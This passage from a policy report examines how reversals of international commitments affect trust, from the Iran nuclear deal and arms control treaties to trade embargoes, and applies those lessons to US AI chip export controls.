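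Leaving an international organisation also seems to hurt the country that leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, linked withdrawal to worse political risk ratings, lower investor confidence and a smaller chance of winning a seat on the UN Security Council. Other states also became less likely to sign treaties with the country that left, although its material losses were limited on average. Investors are not party to the organisation, so their reaction seems to conflict with Schmidt's finding about outsiders. But countries that leave are often losing power or diverging from other members' policies, and either could worry investors by itself.

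*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that states withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, and that about half later returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s, rejoined in 2003, left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. A government that dismantles part of its nuclear programme in return for a promise risks much more than UNESCO's members do when they readmit a country that may leave again.

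### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, a level suited to power stations, and could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would inspect its sites.

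President Obama treated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment and never submitted it to the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Much of the American sanctions relief took the form of waivers and orders that a president could withdraw, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw an export licence. President Trump did so in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. He objected above all that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles.

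Iran's president said that the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal had destroyed mutual trust. Schmidt notes that countries outside the deal reacted more mildly. Japan worried about the deal's future but did not criticise the United States, and Australia's prime minister pointed out that Trump had long promised to leave.

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. From May 2019 it abandoned them in stages about sixty days apart. It exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level, expanded its research on centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), restarted enrichment at the underground Fordow site and finally dropped the cap on centrifuge numbers. Iranian officials said they would undo these steps if sanctions relief returned. In 2021 Iran restricted inspections and began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical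 step from weapons grade.

Negotiators tried to restore the Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022. Because the US had already left once, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again. The Biden administration could not give one, because a political commitment does not bind a successor and the Senate was very unlikely to approve a treaty. But the talks also stalled over an IAEA investigation into undeclared nuclear material and the US terrorist listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so they might have failed even with a believable guarantee.

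Judging by the timing, the American exit from the nuclear deal probably caused most of the expansion of Iran's nuclear program after 2019. Some growth would have come anyway, since the deal's limits on centrifuges were due to ease from the mid-2020s. The exit's effect on trust is much harder to judge, because the two governments had been hostile since 1979 and had little trust to lose.

### How snapback worked, and what followed

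The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which included an automatic penalty known as snapback. If any participant notified the Council that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. The snapback power was due to lapse on 18 October 2025.

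The United States tried in August 2020 to trigger snapback, a penalty its own diplomats had helped design. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mainly because Washington had left the deal and so was no longer a participant. The United States had lost the use of the penalty by leaving.

Britain, France and Germany succeeded in restoring United Nations sanctions on Iran five years later. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The three governments began the snapback process on 28 August 2025, according to DiCarlo (2025), in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*. Only four Council members voted in September to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. Britain later told the Council, according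 to a United Nations meeting transcript, that snapback had brought six earlier resolutions back into force.

Russia, China and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme (Security Council Report, 2025). The Europeans and their supporters reply that only the paragraphs suspending sanctions expired. Iran's ambassador argued that the UN Secretary-General no longer had a mandate even to report on the matter, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

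The UN sanctions on Iran could be restored without Russian or Chinese votes, but administering them required those votes. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the Council's sanctions committee was still paralysed in September 2026, when the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. A week later, Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, although 11 members supported it, according to Massoud (2026) in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. The US has since sought a new monitoring body and, according to VOA, accused Russia of breaching the restored sanctions by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026.

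The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. After an April ceasefire, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June. US officials said the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Iran thus accepted relief that a president could withdraw as easily as Trump had in 2018. But Iran had just fought a war, which gave it a strong reason to sign even if it distrusted the United States.

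The two sides missed their August deadline for a final agreement, and on 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed one (Xiong, 2026, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*). Iran's foreign minister then said that his country did not trust Washington but was still prepared to negotiate (Xinhua, 2026, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*). That distrust cannot be attributed to the abandoned deal alone, because there have also been two rounds of bombing since 2018.

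### North Korea and the example of Libya

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let IAEA inspectors monitor them. The United States promised to arrange two nuclear reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. This was also a political deal that no president had put to the Senate.

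The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but much of the rest of the deal went badly. Republicans won Congress weeks after the signing and were reluctant to fund it. Oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had been secretly acquiring technology to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. US officials confronted it in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

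The United States and North Korea each blamed the other for the collapse of the Agreed Framework. North Korea seems to have begun its enrichment effort in the late 1990s, when the reactors it had been promised were already behind schedule. It may have been hedging because it had come to doubt that the United States would keep its promise, or it may never have intended to disarm. The same actions fit both explanations, so the case is weak evidence that American unreliability caused North Korea to build the bomb.

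North Korean officials also cite Libya. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States and Britain restored normal relations over the next few years. In 2011 NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament bargain was a trick to prepare Libya for invasion. When John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials objected angrily.

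Libya bears on the credibility of assurances, which are promises not to punish, or to stop punishing, a state that complies. The United States and Britain had never guaranteed Gaddafi's survival, so it is hard to call the intervention a breach. But a government that has given up a weapons programme cannot rebuild it in the few weeks it may take for its partners' interests to change. North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons before the uprising, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them. Libya's fate better explains why the United States later found it hard to reassure North Korea, although a government that wants to keep its weapons would cite Libya even if it found the example unpersuasive.

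### From the ABM Treaty to the end of New START

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. About three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty, which cut deployed long-range warheads.

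Russia responded to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. In 2018 Putin also presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to the withdrawal. Russia might have built them anyway, but it was still objecting to the withdrawal two American presidents and several agreements later.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and its NATO allies supported its finding that Russia had violated the treaty. Some critics of arms control think governments usually wait too long to respond to violations. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank,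 argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents’ non-compliance". On this view, leaving after a violation makes a state more credible, because its partners learn that violations have consequences.

The Senate had approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but Republicans and Democrats later disagreed about leaving it. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports polling in which 73% of Republicans supported withdrawal and 74% of Democrats opposed it. Republicans were less united on the Iran deal, which the Senate had never approved. In that case, 51% of Republicans supported withdrawal and 84% of Democrats opposed it.

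New START, signed in 2010, was the last agreement limiting the long-range weapons of the United States and Russia. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments extended it for five years without conditions in early 2021, under a new US president and less than two years after the INF Treaty ended, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

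New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no formal agreement followed. Later that month, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side now has inspectors to verify compliance. The war in Ukraine explains this outcome better than the exits of 2002 and 2019, since the two governments reached new agreements after both.

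### Partners kept signing

| Agreement | Form | How it ended | Next agreement between the main parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ratified treaty | US exit with notice, 2002 | Moscow Treaty, about three weeks before the exit took effect |
| Agreed Framework | Political deal | Collapse after mutual accusations, 2002–03 | Joint statement on denuclearisation, September 2005 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political deal endorsed by the Security Council | US exit despite reported Iranian compliance, 2018 | Memorandum, June 2026 |
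| INF Treaty | Ratified treaty | US exit with notice after alleged Russian cheating, 2019 | Extension of New START, early 2021 |

The longest gap between an exit and a new agreement followed the US exit from the Iran deal, and the shortest followed its exit from the ABM Treaty, although the United States left neither because of a proven violation. Four cases are far too few to establish a rule, and the quality of the new agreements varied greatly. For instance, the 2005 statement with North Korea did not prevent a nuclear test a year later.

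Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a state harder to predict. If a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, it has little reason to negotiate. If upheaval in the rival state lowers that figure to 50%, a deal with intrusive inspections may be worth the risk. Upheaval can also raise the expected chance that a friendly state would cheat, say from 10% to 50%. That state then has reason to want a formal agreement, because its partners no longer feel safe with an informal understanding.

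Vaynman's argument suggests that reversals in US chip policy could lead US partners to ask for more written commitments. But the argument depends on partners being unsure what the US will do. If a government reverses itself often enough, its partners may become fairly sure that it will do so again.

### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

The main alternative explanation for failed arms control concerns inspections rather than states' records. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections good enough to catch cheating often also expose military secrets. The inspected state must then fear that its rival will use what the inspections reveal. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two states will not reach a deal, however honest they are.

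In their model, a state can try to arm secretly in each period. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw as punishment. G is what the cheater would gain by arming successfully instead of being caught and punished, and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side is the expected loss from punishment, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

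With illustrative values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, k = 0.1 and G = 6, monitoring has to catch at least 43% of failed attempts. For a more powerful weapon, with G = 8, it has to catch 68%. If inspections that catch more than 65% would reveal enough to tempt the inspecting state to attack, the two states can limit the first weapon but not the second.

The formula doesn't include either side's past behaviour, but expecting a reversal can still matter because it makes the deal worth less. If the risk of reversal reduced S from 2 to 1.5, limiting the first weapon would require a detection rate of 66%, just above the safe level. A poor record and a need for secrecy can therefore combine to block an agreement that neither would block alone.

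Coe and Vaynman's cases support the view that secrecy matters. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the sites inspectors most wanted to see included his palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not military aircraft, which civilian factories could quickly switch to making. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was.

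The INF negotiations show that better technology can make it easier to verify compliance without exposing military secrets. American negotiators at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, until officials in Washington realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants. Under the final treaty, a sensor at a Soviet factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small, so the problem may be worse for a country such as North Korea.

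Secrecy better explains why states fail to reach arms control agreements than why they abandon them. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Iran had accepted inspections and inspectors were reporting that it was complying. A state can use monitoring to check that its partner isn't cheating, but not to predict whether the partner will openly withdraw after its next election.

### Which exits do the chip reversals resemble?

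The end of the Samsung and SK Hynix authorisation comes closest to a lawful exit with notice. BIS gave about four months' notice, and the annual licences softened the loss, as a replacement arrangement did with the ABM Treaty. South Korea's government was the partner affected by the exit, so Schmidt's findings suggest that its trust should suffer most.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 looks more like a treaty withdrawal after alleged cheating, because BIS justified it by citing the risk that chips would reach Chinese users. But the suspected evaders are mostly companies, and Malaysia had signed no agreement comparable to the INF Treaty. There is also no equivalent of the IAEA, with inspectors who could tell both governments whether chips had been diverted.

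The truce with China over the Affiliates Rule and rare earths resembles the Iran deal more closely than the Diffusion Rule does. A new president discarded the Diffusion Rule, as one had the Iran deal, but no foreign government had yet given up anything in return for the relief the rule offered. The truce, like the Iran deal, depends on relief that the executive can withdraw without asking the legislature. China has less to fear than Iran did, since it has only suspended its own controls and can restore them in a day. But if the United States let the Affiliates Rule return in January 2027 while China was still keeping its side of the truce, Chinese officials could fairly compare the decision with the American exit from the Iran deal in 2018.

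## What happened to trade when suppliers changed the rules?

Trade disputes leave a record of prices and quantities, so economists can estimate what a believable promise is worth and how much business a supplier loses by changing its terms. Suppliers often lose a lot of business after such a change, but the change usually explains only part of the loss.

### How hold-up works

Hold-up means exploiting a partner who has already made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. Suppose a buyer spends 60 on a facility that runs only on one supplier's goods. The output will be worth 100, the goods cost the supplier 20 to make, and the two sides agree on a price of 25. The buyer expects a profit of 100 − 60 − 25 = 15.

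Once the facility is built, the buyer can recover only 10 by scrapping it, so it will pay up to 90 for the goods rather than close. At that price it loses 50. Even if the supplier only reopens bargaining and they split the gains from continuing equally, the price rises to 55 and the buyer loses 15. A buyer who foresees this does not build, and the supplier forgoes a profit of 5.

A rival supplier can solve the problem without selling anything. If the facility could also run on the rival's inferior goods and bring in 70 after paying for them, the buyer would refuse to pay the original supplier more than 30. The buyer would then make at least 10, so it would build the facility.

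The supplier may want a political concession instead of a higher price. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, argues that states pass up productive investments because they would give another state more power to demand such concessions. Institutions that help enforce agreements should therefore increase trade most between states with the most to fear from each other. As this predicts, Carnegie found that World Trade Organization membership raised trade most between politically dissimilar states. She also found that it raised fixed investment and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts.

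Countries often join the WTO when their foreign relations are already improving, which could explain some of the extra trade. This explanation fits the result for contract-intensive goods less well, because better relations should increase trade in other goods too. But WTO rules give chip buyers little protection, because the rules contain an exception for national security. When China filed a complaint about the US chip controls in December 2022, the US replied that the WTO was not the right place to judge national security issues.

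### The cost of a threat that nobody carried out

From 1980, Chinese goods entered the United States at normal tariff rates, but the president had to renew this status every year and Congress could vote to end it. Without renewal, the average tariff would have jumped from about 4% to about 31%, the level left over from the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Congress never ended the status, and in 2000 it passed legislation making the normal rates permanent. China joined the WTO in December 2001. These changes barely affected the tariffs that Chinese exporters actually paid.

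The threat mattered because firms cannot recover the start-up costs of exporting, such as adapting a product and finding distributors. Suppose a firm must spend 100 to enter the US market. It will earn 12 a year at low tariffs or 6 at high ones, and it values each year's profit at 0.9 of the previous year's. Next year Congress will set the tariff permanently, with a 20% chance of choosing the high rate.

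- If the firm enters now, it can expect a net gain of 12 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60) − 100 = 9.2.
- If it waits and enters only after a favourable vote, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × (120 − 100) = 14.4.

In this example, the firm does better to wait if the risk is above about 6%, even though entering immediately would be profitable up to a risk of 37%. If Congress held the same vote every year, the 6% limit would apply each time, and the firm might never enter.

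In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) measured this effect by comparing Chinese industries that would have faced much higher tariffs if the annual renewal had failed with those that had little to lose. They measured exposure as the share of profit that the higher tariff would destroy. For an industry with the average rates and a demand elasticity of 3, that share is 1 − (1.04/1.31)³, or about half. If uncertainty had been holding firms back, exports should have grown fastest after 2001 in the industries with the most to lose.

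Handley and Limão estimate that the reduced threat of a trade war accounts for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. The reduced threat also lowered US prices, and the gain to consumers was equivalent to a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. In an earlier version, *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (2013), they estimated that the reduced threat explained 22–30% of Chinese exports to the United States after China joined the WTO.

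Trade responds slowly to policy, which complicates these estimates. VoxChina's *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, a summary of research by Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl, cites a finding that trade takes ten years to double after countries create a free-trade area. Some of the growth after 2001 may therefore have been a late response to the low tariffs of 1980. Buyers also stockpile when they fear a tariff. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, conclude that trade may hold up before an expected tariff increase and then fall sharply even if the increase never comes. A surge in orders before a deadline is therefore weak evidence that buyers trust the supplier.

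The main lesson for chip buyers is that a revocable permission can deter investment even if nobody revokes it. Even if BIS left every Malaysian licence untouched for ten years, investors could still decide against projects there because they feared it might revoke one.

The tariff changes of 2025 and 2026 are too recent for an estimate like Handley and Limão's, which needed several years of data. The US raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025 and cut them to 30% in May, initially for 90 days. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise tariffs, so exporters now have to predict court rulings as well as the president's decisions.

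Soybeans offer some early evidence of how repeated tariff disputes affect a trade. According to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025), China took about 60% of US soybean exports before 2018, when it imposed a 25% retaliatory tariff in the trade war. Its share dropped to 18% that year and had recovered only to around 50% by 2024. Brazil's soybean exports grew by almost 40% between 2017 and 2024, while American exports stayed at around two billion bushels. In September 2025, during the next round of the dispute, China imported no American soybeans. It started buying again after a truce that autumn. According to the White House, China agreed in the truce to buy at least 25 million tonnes a year until 2028.

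China's own tariffs caused much of the fall, so these figures reflect damage from a trade war rather than distrust of a supplier. But the incomplete recovery between 2018 and 2024 suggests that buyers who have found another supplier do not automatically return when the dispute eases.

### Why buyers leave a dominant supplier

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* why a country might give up a better foreign product to escape pressure from its supplier. Their main example is financial services, such as payment systems, which become more useful as more people use them. In their model, the dominant supplier, or "hegemon", runs a global system, and every other country can develop a smaller one at home.

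The model has three stages. Each government first decides how far to tax, subsidise or restrict its firms' use of the two systems. The hegemon then offers foreign firms continued access in return for money, changes in what they buy, or political concessions. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

Let V be a firm's profit with access to the global system, and V° its profit without it. The firm will accept a demand T as long as

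V − T ≥ V°.

The hegemon therefore asks for T = V − V°, which leaves the firm with V° whether it accepts or not. Improving the global system raises V, but the hegemon takes the entire gain. The firm's government can help the firm only by raising V°.

Suppose V is 100. V° is 60 if the country has relied on its home system, but only 40 if it has used the global system and let the home one decline. If the country uses the global system, the hegemon takes 60 and leaves it with 40. The government therefore bans the global system, so the country keeps 60 and the hegemon gets nothing.

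In the basic model every country does this, and all of them end up worse off than if the hegemon had been unable to coerce anyone. One country's departure can also lead others to leave, because it makes the global system less useful to those that remain.

The hegemon can do better by limiting itself in advance. If it commits to taking only 20% of V, a country using the global system keeps 80, more than the 60 it would get from a ban, so the hegemon collects 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that committing to a small enough share always leaves the hegemon better off than having no limit. They interpret bodies such as the WTO partly as a way for a powerful state to make such a commitment.

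Their theorem assumes that the hegemon can bind itself. Once a country has neglected its home system, the hegemon could take 60 instead of the promised 20, the same temptation Washington faces after Malaysia has built its data centres. Complete separation is also an extreme result. In the more general model, countries usually separate only partially, and their best policy is to do nothing if there are neither economies of scale nor effects on prices.

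A supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input. In the kind of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, if the elasticity of substitution between suppliers of an imported input is 3, losing a supplier with 85% of the market multiplies the buyer's effective cost by about 2.6. Losing one with 95% multiplies it by about 4.5. A small second source may therefore give a buyer a lot of security, and a dominant supplier has reason to worry about even modest defections.

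### Soybeans, 1973

In the winter of 1972–73, an El Niño damaged Peru's anchovy catch, then an important source of protein for animal feed. Farmers turned to soybeans and the price soared. President Nixon, who was trying to control inflation, stopped US soybean exports in June 1973. By 1 October his administration had ended the embargo and reinstated contracts, because the crop was larger than expected.

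The United States grew about 70% of the world's soybeans. Japan imported 97% of its supply and relied on American farmers for 90%. The US government cancelled Japanese contracts without consulting Japan, which Colussi and colleagues say raised doubts there about the United States as a supplier of staple foods. The European Community responded by subsidising its own oilseeds, and the resulting trade disputes with the United States lasted into the early 1990s.

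In 1974 Japan set up an aid agency that later financed soybean production in the Cerrado, a Brazilian savanna whose soil people had considered too poor for large-scale farming. The programme ran for about 20 years and cost the two governments billions of dollars. The Cerrado now produces over 60% of Brazil's soybeans. Brazil planted 19 million acres of soybeans in 1977 and 117 million in the most recent season Colussi and colleagues cover, while the US area grew from 58 million to 86 million. Brazil overtook the United States as a soybean exporter in 2013.

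The timing makes it hard to accept an interviewee's claim to CNN (2019) that the embargo "basically" created the Brazilian soybean industry. Japan's programme had little effect on production in the 1970s, and according to farmdoc daily (2018), the US share of world soybean exports was higher in 1979–80 than in 1977–78. Brazil took forty years to overtake the United States, and by then the largest buyer was China, which now accounts for about 60% of world imports.

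Brazil also had other reasons to expand. The Earth Policy Institute traces Brazil's opportunity to the anchovy collapse of 1972, which had pushed up prices before Nixon imposed the embargo. *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists the embargo as only the fifth factor. Much of the early growth was in the temperate south, and Brazilian researchers then had to breed varieties that would grow nearer the equator. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Soybeans, Agriculture, and Policy in Brazil* also cites the economic reforms of the 1990s, which removed many trade barriers.

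The embargo probably brought Japanese money and expertise to the Cerrado earlier than they would otherwise have come, but it cannot explain most of what Brazil did with them.

### Grain for the Soviet Union, 1980–81

Washington restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1974 and 1975 because it feared that large Soviet purchases would raise prices at home. The two governments then signed a five-year agreement that required Moscow to buy at least six million tonnes a year from October 1976 and allowed it to buy two million more without asking.

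President Carter embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The embargo ran from 4 January 1980 to 24 April 1981, according to the agricultural economist Zulauf. It stopped only sales beyond the eight million tonnes covered by the grain agreement, so it was a policy reversal but did not breach the agreement.

The embargo denied the Soviet Union 17 million tonnes of grain in the year to September 1980. The country replaced half of this from other suppliers, according to the CIA's *USSR*, an assessment of how it adjusted. Argentina refused to cooperate with the embargo, and other exporters sold more than American officials had projected. The Soviet Union imported 28 million tonnes of grain instead of an expected 36 million.

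The United States supplied 58% of Soviet grain imports in 1975–79. *USSR Agricultural Trade* (Zeimetz, 1991) puts the US share at 21% in 1980 and 24% in 1981–83, although the Soviet Union imported more grain in 1981–83 than in the five years before the embargo. Moscow signed long-term agreements with Argentina in 1980 and Canada in 1981. The Canadian agreement covered 25 million tonnes over five years, and the Soviet Union and Canada signed another of the same size in 1986.

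The embargo clearly caused the sudden drop in 1980, but why the share stayed low afterwards is less certain. Zeimetz thinks it would probably have shrunk anyway, because relations between the superpowers had worsened, rival exporters had expanded and the dollar had risen. A 1986 US Department of Agriculture study also attributed most of the wider decline in American grain exports to the dollar. Critics complained that the study neglected the damage to the country's reputation as a supplier. Bookins, in *Domestic Policy Response Caused Long Term Damage*, put more weight on the changes to US farm policy that followed embargoes.

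Some of the evidence does point to trust. In *Effects On The Ussr Of The 1980 U.S. Embargo On Agricultural Exports* (1987), Zeimetz suggests that uncertainty over whether Washington would renew the grain agreement may have discouraged Soviet purchases for two years after the embargo. That would fit Handley and Limão's mechanism, since doubt about future access would have reduced trade after the restriction had ended. But the damage was temporary, and by 1989 the Soviet Union was the largest foreign market for American grain. By then, Congress had given signed farm export contracts some legal protection against future embargoes.

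### Enriched uranium in the 1970s

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. At the start of the 1970s, the United States did nearly all the enrichment outside the communist countries. From 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the US enrichment plants, required long contracts that committed customers years before they needed fuel. In July 1974 it stopped taking new orders because it had already sold its planned capacity, and it did not resume for several years. It also told some foreign customers that their existing contracts were conditional.

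Congress changed the terms again in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required importing countries without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities and directed the president to renegotiate existing agreements. India had built its Tarapur power station with American help, under a 1963 agreement that promised US fuel for 30 years. The United States now wanted safeguards that the agreement had not required, and India refused. American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. This is close to a textbook case of hold-up, except that India had itself changed the circumstances by testing a nuclear device in 1974.

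By the mid-1980s the United States had only about half of the enrichment market. But its main competitors predated the restrictions. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to create the enrichment company Urenco. The Soviet Union signed its first contract to enrich uranium for France in 1971, and France founded Eurodif with several partners in 1973. European governments wanted their own enrichment industry regardless of US policy.

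The closed order book gave these ventures customers when they needed long contracts to finance their plants. After Eurodif's plant opened in 1979, high American prices, a strong dollar and cancelled reactor projects reduced US sales. The restrictions probably sped up the loss of a monopoly that was ending anyway.

### Satellites and the munitions list, 1999–2014

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department's more lenient ones. Congress, alarmed by allegations that US manufacturers had passed missile-related know-how to China while investigating failed launches, ordered the satellites back onto the munitions list from March 1999. The stricter treatment lasted until November 2014. Of these four cases, this case most resembles the chip record, because it began as a reversal of a recent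 loosening and concerned technology leaking to China.

Under the munitions rules, a single controlled American part could give the US government a say in where a European satellite was sent. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by designing satellites without such parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in April 2005, six years after the rules changed. But in 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, gave up the product line after US officials decided that some components it had bought as uncontrolled needed munitions licences.

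Industry estimates of the US share of satellite manufacturing vary, but most show a fall from well over 60% in the late 1990s to half or less about ten years later. The telecoms crash of 2000–01 happened in the same period, and European manufacturers had merged and received government support. Operators also order only a couple of dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts can change the shares a lot.

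In a US government survey published in 2007, space companies said the controls cost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales. That loss is small compared with the fall in market share. The companies could have exaggerated because they wanted looser rules, but they could also have missed customers who never asked them for a bid.

### How chips differ

| Good | What switching supplier involves | How well it keeps | US position before the change |
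|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | Buying the same crop elsewhere | Months to a few years | About 70% of world production |
| Grain | Buying elsewhere, sometimes a different grain | Several years | 58% of Soviet imports |
| Enriched uranium | Using a rival plant, once one exists | Decades | Nearly all of the non-communist market |
| Satellites | Redesigning around controlled parts | About 15 years in service | Well over half of manufacturing |
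| AI chips | Adapting software and systems to another chip | Loses much of its value within a few years | Nvidia designs most AI chips on sale |

Chip buyers have fewer substitutes than the Soviet Union had in 1980. A mill can use Argentine wheat in place of American wheat, but developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips and must rework and test it before switching to others. US law also covers many of the alternatives. Argentina could ignore Carter's embargo, but AMD is an American company, and US foreign-direct product rules apply to many chips made in Taiwan. The satellite case is a better guide than the grain embargo, and it suggests that a buyer may spend years removing American technology from its products and still be subject to American law.

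Short supply interruptions cost buyers more when chips become obsolete quickly. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year, a six-month delay costs the buyer about 16% of its value. Stockpiling also helps less with chips than with enriched uranium, which a utility can keep for decades, because stored chips keep losing value.

Because chips become obsolete, both sides also get repeated chances to change course. A data centre's building and grid connection may last for decades, while its owner might replace the chips every five years or so. At each replacement, the supplier can impose new terms on an owner who has already paid for the building. But the owner can also switch suppliers then, which the owner of a satellite already in orbit cannot do.

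A rival chipmaker has a harder task than Brazil's farmers did. Once Brazilian researchers had bred a soybean for the tropics, it competed with a crop that changed slowly. Nvidia releases a better chip every year or two, so a rival can improve quickly and still remain behind. But because the US has a near-monopoly, a rival can weaken American leverage without catching up. If alternatives outside US control could meet 15% of a country's needs instead of 5%, the illustrative cost of losing American chips would fall by more than 40%, even if most of the country's data centres still used Nvidia.

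## How have other states responded to the chip reversals?

Some governments now pay for alternatives to American chips, and China has turned away chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. Neither fact proves that the reversals reduced trust in the United States, because these governments had other reasons for their choices.

A government that has lost trust in Washington might spend money on chips worse than those it can buy today, or refuse chips that its companies could use at a profit. It might also ask for stronger guarantees before it builds, or decline to match American export controls. Its officials might say outright that Washington is unreliable. Such statements are the weakest evidence of lost trust, because a minister might blame Washington to justify subsidies for local chipmakers, or keep quiet while waiting for a licence. Refusing a profitable offer is much stronger evidence,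 because the government gives something up.

A programme that began before May 2025 cannot be a response to reversals that came later. Buyers also resent losing access to chips whether or not anyone had said they could buy them, so a protest against a new control may not be about inconsistency.

### China turns chips away

In July 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. On 15 July the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China was getting roughly America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Three Chinese regulators found the remarks insulting and worked together to discourage companies from buying the H20, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Within a week the internet regulator had told companies such as ByteDance and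 Alibaba to stop placing new orders, as Notebookcheck reports. It gave security as the reason and used "window guidance", informal instructions that Chinese companies rarely ignore.

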